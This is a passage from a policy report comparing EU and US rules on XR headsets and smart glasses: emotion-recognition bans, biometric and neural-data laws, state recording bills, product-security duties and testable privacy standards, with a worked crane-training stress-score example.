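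The recitals count anger, shame and amusement as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the ban does not cover alarms for tired drivers. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the exceptions are narrow and do not permit general monitoring of stress at work. The guidelines do allow software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam to see where they are looking, because it infers no emotion.

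The Act also bans biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban would cover a system that guessed a Beat Saber player's politics from movement, even if its guesses were poor, but not one that guessed age or income, which Nair and colleagues could infer more accurately.

Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, testing and human oversight. These duties were due on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in June to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The delay took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It does not apply to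 the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

### Product security

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products with a data connection, including the maker's own cloud service if the product needs it to work. The assistant on a pair of glasses therefore falls under the Act even though its model runs on a server. Makers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must process only the data the product needs. They must also normally supply security updates for at least five years. Most of these requirements apply only from December 11, 2027.

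The reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. A flaw that researchers demonstrate and report privately, as with the Vision Pro's Persona, does not trigger this duty unless someone has used it in an attack. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own regulation, so a surgical headset may fall outside the Act.

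| EU rule | What it means for headsets and glasses | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A legal basis for collecting personal data, with stricter rules for sensitive data | May 25, 2018 |
| AI Act, bans | No emotion inference at work or in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Radio equipment rules | Basic network and privacy protection for connected wearables | August 1, 2025 |
| AI Act, transparency | Deployers must tell people they are exposed to emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 |
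| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Warnings about exploited vulnerabilities | September 11, 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Testing and oversight of permitted emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Secure design and updates | December 11, 2027 |

Neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers misleading posters. The AI Act explicitly requires protection against adversarial examples, but only for high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include an assistant that tells a blind person whether there are stairs ahead. The Cyber Resilience Act might cover the problem as a product vulnerability, but it was written with software flaws in mind. It is unclear how a maker would show that a VLM has no known exploitable weakness when researchers keep finding new wordings that mislead these models.

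### American lists of body data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the state and sometimes on the wearer's age. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, not gaze or body movement. A company needs a written release before collecting any of the protected identifiers, and people can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless.

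By contrast, the amended federal children's privacy rule, which covers online services for children under 13, protects any biometric identifier that "can be used" for automated recognition, including gait patterns. The compliance deadline is April 22, 2026. This definition seems to fit motion telemetry much better, and the rule can cover a kind of data without a new law if evidence shows that the data identifies people.

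Several states have also added brain and nerve data to their privacy laws. California was the second to do so, after Colorado, according to Pluribus News' *Which tech bills Newsom signed, vetoed*. California protects measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Colorado covers such data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Connecticut covers only data from the central nervous system.

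| Data | Illinois biometric identifier | Biometric identifier under the children's rule | California neural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan for login | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positions of the finger joints | Arguably, as hand geometry | If it can identify the child | No |
| Head and hand movement | No | Probably | No |
| Gaze path | No | If it can identify the child | Probably not |
| Muscle signals from a wristband | No | If they can identify the child | Arguably |
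| Stress score calculated from gaze | No | No | No |

No court has yet ruled on the entries marked "arguably." For example, the wristband measures electrical activity that nerves trigger in muscles. A maker could call this muscle data, while a regulator could call it a measurement of the peripheral nervous system.

### Laws on smart glasses

Louisiana has the broadest smart-glasses law found so far. Under Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 410* (2026), a participant in a conversation may not use eyeglasses to record or transcribe it unless everyone else in it has been told. The exceptions remove much of the protection. They include recordings in the wearer's own home, workplace or vehicle, and any recording by someone who is not part of the conversation. For example, a man who silently films a massage worker from across the room need not tell her, though he must if he questions her on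 camera.

To win damages, the person filmed must prove actual harm from both the recording and its distribution. The law also has no exception for disability, so it seems to require a deaf wearer whose glasses caption speech to announce this at every conversation, which is a lot to ask of someone who may not keep a recording.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1130, which would have required a noticeable recording signal on wearable devices from 2028 and made it a crime to disable one. The bill would also have made it a misdemeanour to record people without consent in places of business where they reasonably expect privacy. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Newsom agreed the problem needs legislation but objected that the bill would cover smartwatches and duplicate existing law.

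Sataua describes a Pennsylvania bill, approved by a House committee in October, that goes beyond recording. It would require visible indicators and bar devices from using biometric data to identify anyone but the user. This would have applied directly to a feature like NameTag. But Pennsylvania's two-year session ended on November 30, and bills that had not passed by then have to start again in January.

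Other states regulate particular places. In the spring, LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators' eyes* found bills on smart glasses, most of which concern schools, including one that Utah enacted. In Illinois, both chambers passed a bill that excludes AI glasses from the hands-free exception for drivers, and Citizen Newspaper Group's *General Assembly Passes Giannoulias Measure Targeting Emerging Distracted Driving Threats* reported that it had gone to the governor. None of these measures deals with what a device infers about its own wearer.

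### A training headset that measures stress

Suppose a company trains crane operators in a headset that estimates their stress from gaze and pupil size, then sends a score to their supervisor. In *Identifying Ethical Challenges in XR Implementations in the Industrial Domain*, Sergeeva, Negri-Ribalta and Lenzini (2025) held workshops with people who work with excavators and similar machines, and one concern was that workers' performance could be evaluated without their knowledge or consent.

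In the EU, the AI Act almost certainly bans this score. The Commission's guidelines treat stress monitoring at work as prohibited, though the company might argue that stress is a physical state, like fatigue. It might also claim the safety exception, but that argument would be weak for a simulator, where no real load can fall. The trainee's consent does not lift the ban, and it would seldom be valid under the GDPR either, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

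Illinois's biometric law does not cover the stress score, but the state's amended Human Rights Act might. Senator Chapin Rose's *New Laws Taking Effect Jan 1 2026* (2025) lists the amendment, which forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as promotion or selection for training, and requires them to notify employees when they use AI for such decisions. If the software mistook an eye condition for stress and the company passed employees over for promotion as a result, those employees could have a claim. Federal disability law also restricts medical examinations of employees, though it is uncertain whether a stress score counts as one.

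| What the headset does | EU | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the supervisor a stress score | Banned | Generally legal, with notice if it affects employment decisions |
| Shows the score only to the trainee | Allowed by the Commission's guidelines if it cannot affect the job | No specific rule |
| Records whether the trainee looked at the load gauge | Legal under GDPR conditions, with high-risk duties from December 2027 if it evaluates workers | Notice if it affects employment decisions |
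| Logs the trainee in by iris | Needs an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent | Needs a written release |

The last row shows how uneven the Illinois rules are. If the company put 200 trainees through an iris login without releases, it could owe them $200,000 if it was negligent or $1 million if it was reckless. The trainees would probably mind secret stress scores more, but the company would owe them nothing for those under the same law.

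### Standards that a tester can check

Few XR privacy standards are testable, in the sense that two laboratories could examine the same headset and agree on whether it passes. Qamar et al. also note that XR lacks globally accepted privacy certificates.

WebXR, the World Wide Web Consortium's specification for web pages that use a headset, requires browsers to stop giving a page the wearer's head position when the page is no longer visible. A tester can check this with a page that keeps requesting the position. The specification also suggests rounding the data or sending it less often to make people harder to recognise. However, it sets no maximum identification rate, so a browser could pass every test and still give a page motion data detailed enough to identify one player among thousands.

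OpenXR, an industry standard that lets one application run on many headsets, has a formal test suite that mostly checks compatibility. Its eye-tracking extension requires a headset with a permission system to withhold gaze data until the application has permission. This rule can be tested, but the standard does not require headsets to have a permission system. It only "strongly" recommends that applications ask wearers before storing or transmitting gaze data.

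The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has useful tests for parts of the problem. ISO/IEC 19795 sets out how to measure the error rates of biometric systems, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test whether they detect fakes held up to the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 would help with an iris login, but it does not cover someone feeding recorded motion straight into the software, which is the likelier attack on a motion login. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies how an organisation manages security, so a certified company can still sell a headset that leaks passwords. ISO/IEC 5927, on the safe use of augmented and virtual reality, is only guidance.

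The non-profit XR Safety Initiative publishes a privacy framework that, as Sergeeva and colleagues describe it, covers assessing risks, informing users, managing privacy and preventing incidents. Developers can use it as a checklist, but it does not define a threshold for passing. The European EN 18031 standards are probably the most practical tests for a product on sale today. They support the radio equipment rules and include requirements for access control and secure updates. However, they also apply to other products, such as baby monitors, and do not address what can be inferred from a user's movements.

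### Whether the law needs a new category

Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues for enforcing existing laws. Every American state already has a law on recording conversations, and hospitals and courts have rules that apply to any camera. Ambrose would ban accessories used to defeat the recording light, much as states ban covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. The strongest argument for this position is that a rule about glasses can fail to address the harm. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* notes that someone could have used a phone to do exactly what California's bill would have made a crime with glasses.

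I-XRAY, the Harvard students' face-search system, is a hard test for this view. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me*, points out that recording laws depend on whether people in a conversation consented, whereas the students' software needed only a face. A stranger could probably have sued in Illinois, where the biometric law covers face scans by individuals as well as companies. Massachusetts, where the students were, had no such law. Existing law was adequate in Illinois but nearly useless in Massachusetts, which is an argument for copying the Illinois rule more widely and applying it to phones too. Ambrose also wants a comprehensive federal privacy law, so the two camps disagree less on this point than they seem to.

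The other camp wants the law to cover inferences about mental and bodily states even when nobody is identified. In 2020, the lawyer Brittan Heller proposed a category called "biometric psychography" for bodily data that reveals what a person likes or feels. Identification is the wrong test for the crane company, because it already knows who is wearing its headset. US federal law has a precedent. Since 1988, it has barred most private employers from using lie detectors, including devices that measure psychological stress, to judge whether employees are honest. The crane company falls outside that law only because it is judging employees' nerves rather than their honesty.

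A worker who loses a promotion because of a gaze-based stress score is no better off if the score is unreliable, and has to find out about the score before challenging it. Both problems remain even if, as opponents can argue, stress detection from gaze has little evidence behind it and ordinary employment law can deal with a bad test.

Kundu and colleagues' sickness detector is an awkward case for a new category because it infers a bodily state for the wearer's own benefit. Requiring separate consent for every such inference would add yet more prompts, and an outright ban would make headsets less safe. However, the detector can work without its result being shared, unlike the supervisor's stress score, which is produced only to be passed on. A rule could therefore allow inferences for the wearer's own use and prohibit sharing them with an employer, insurer or advertiser. The EU's guidelines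 already draw roughly this line for training at work, but the workplace ban doesn't cover a game that sells inferences about its players' moods to advertisers.
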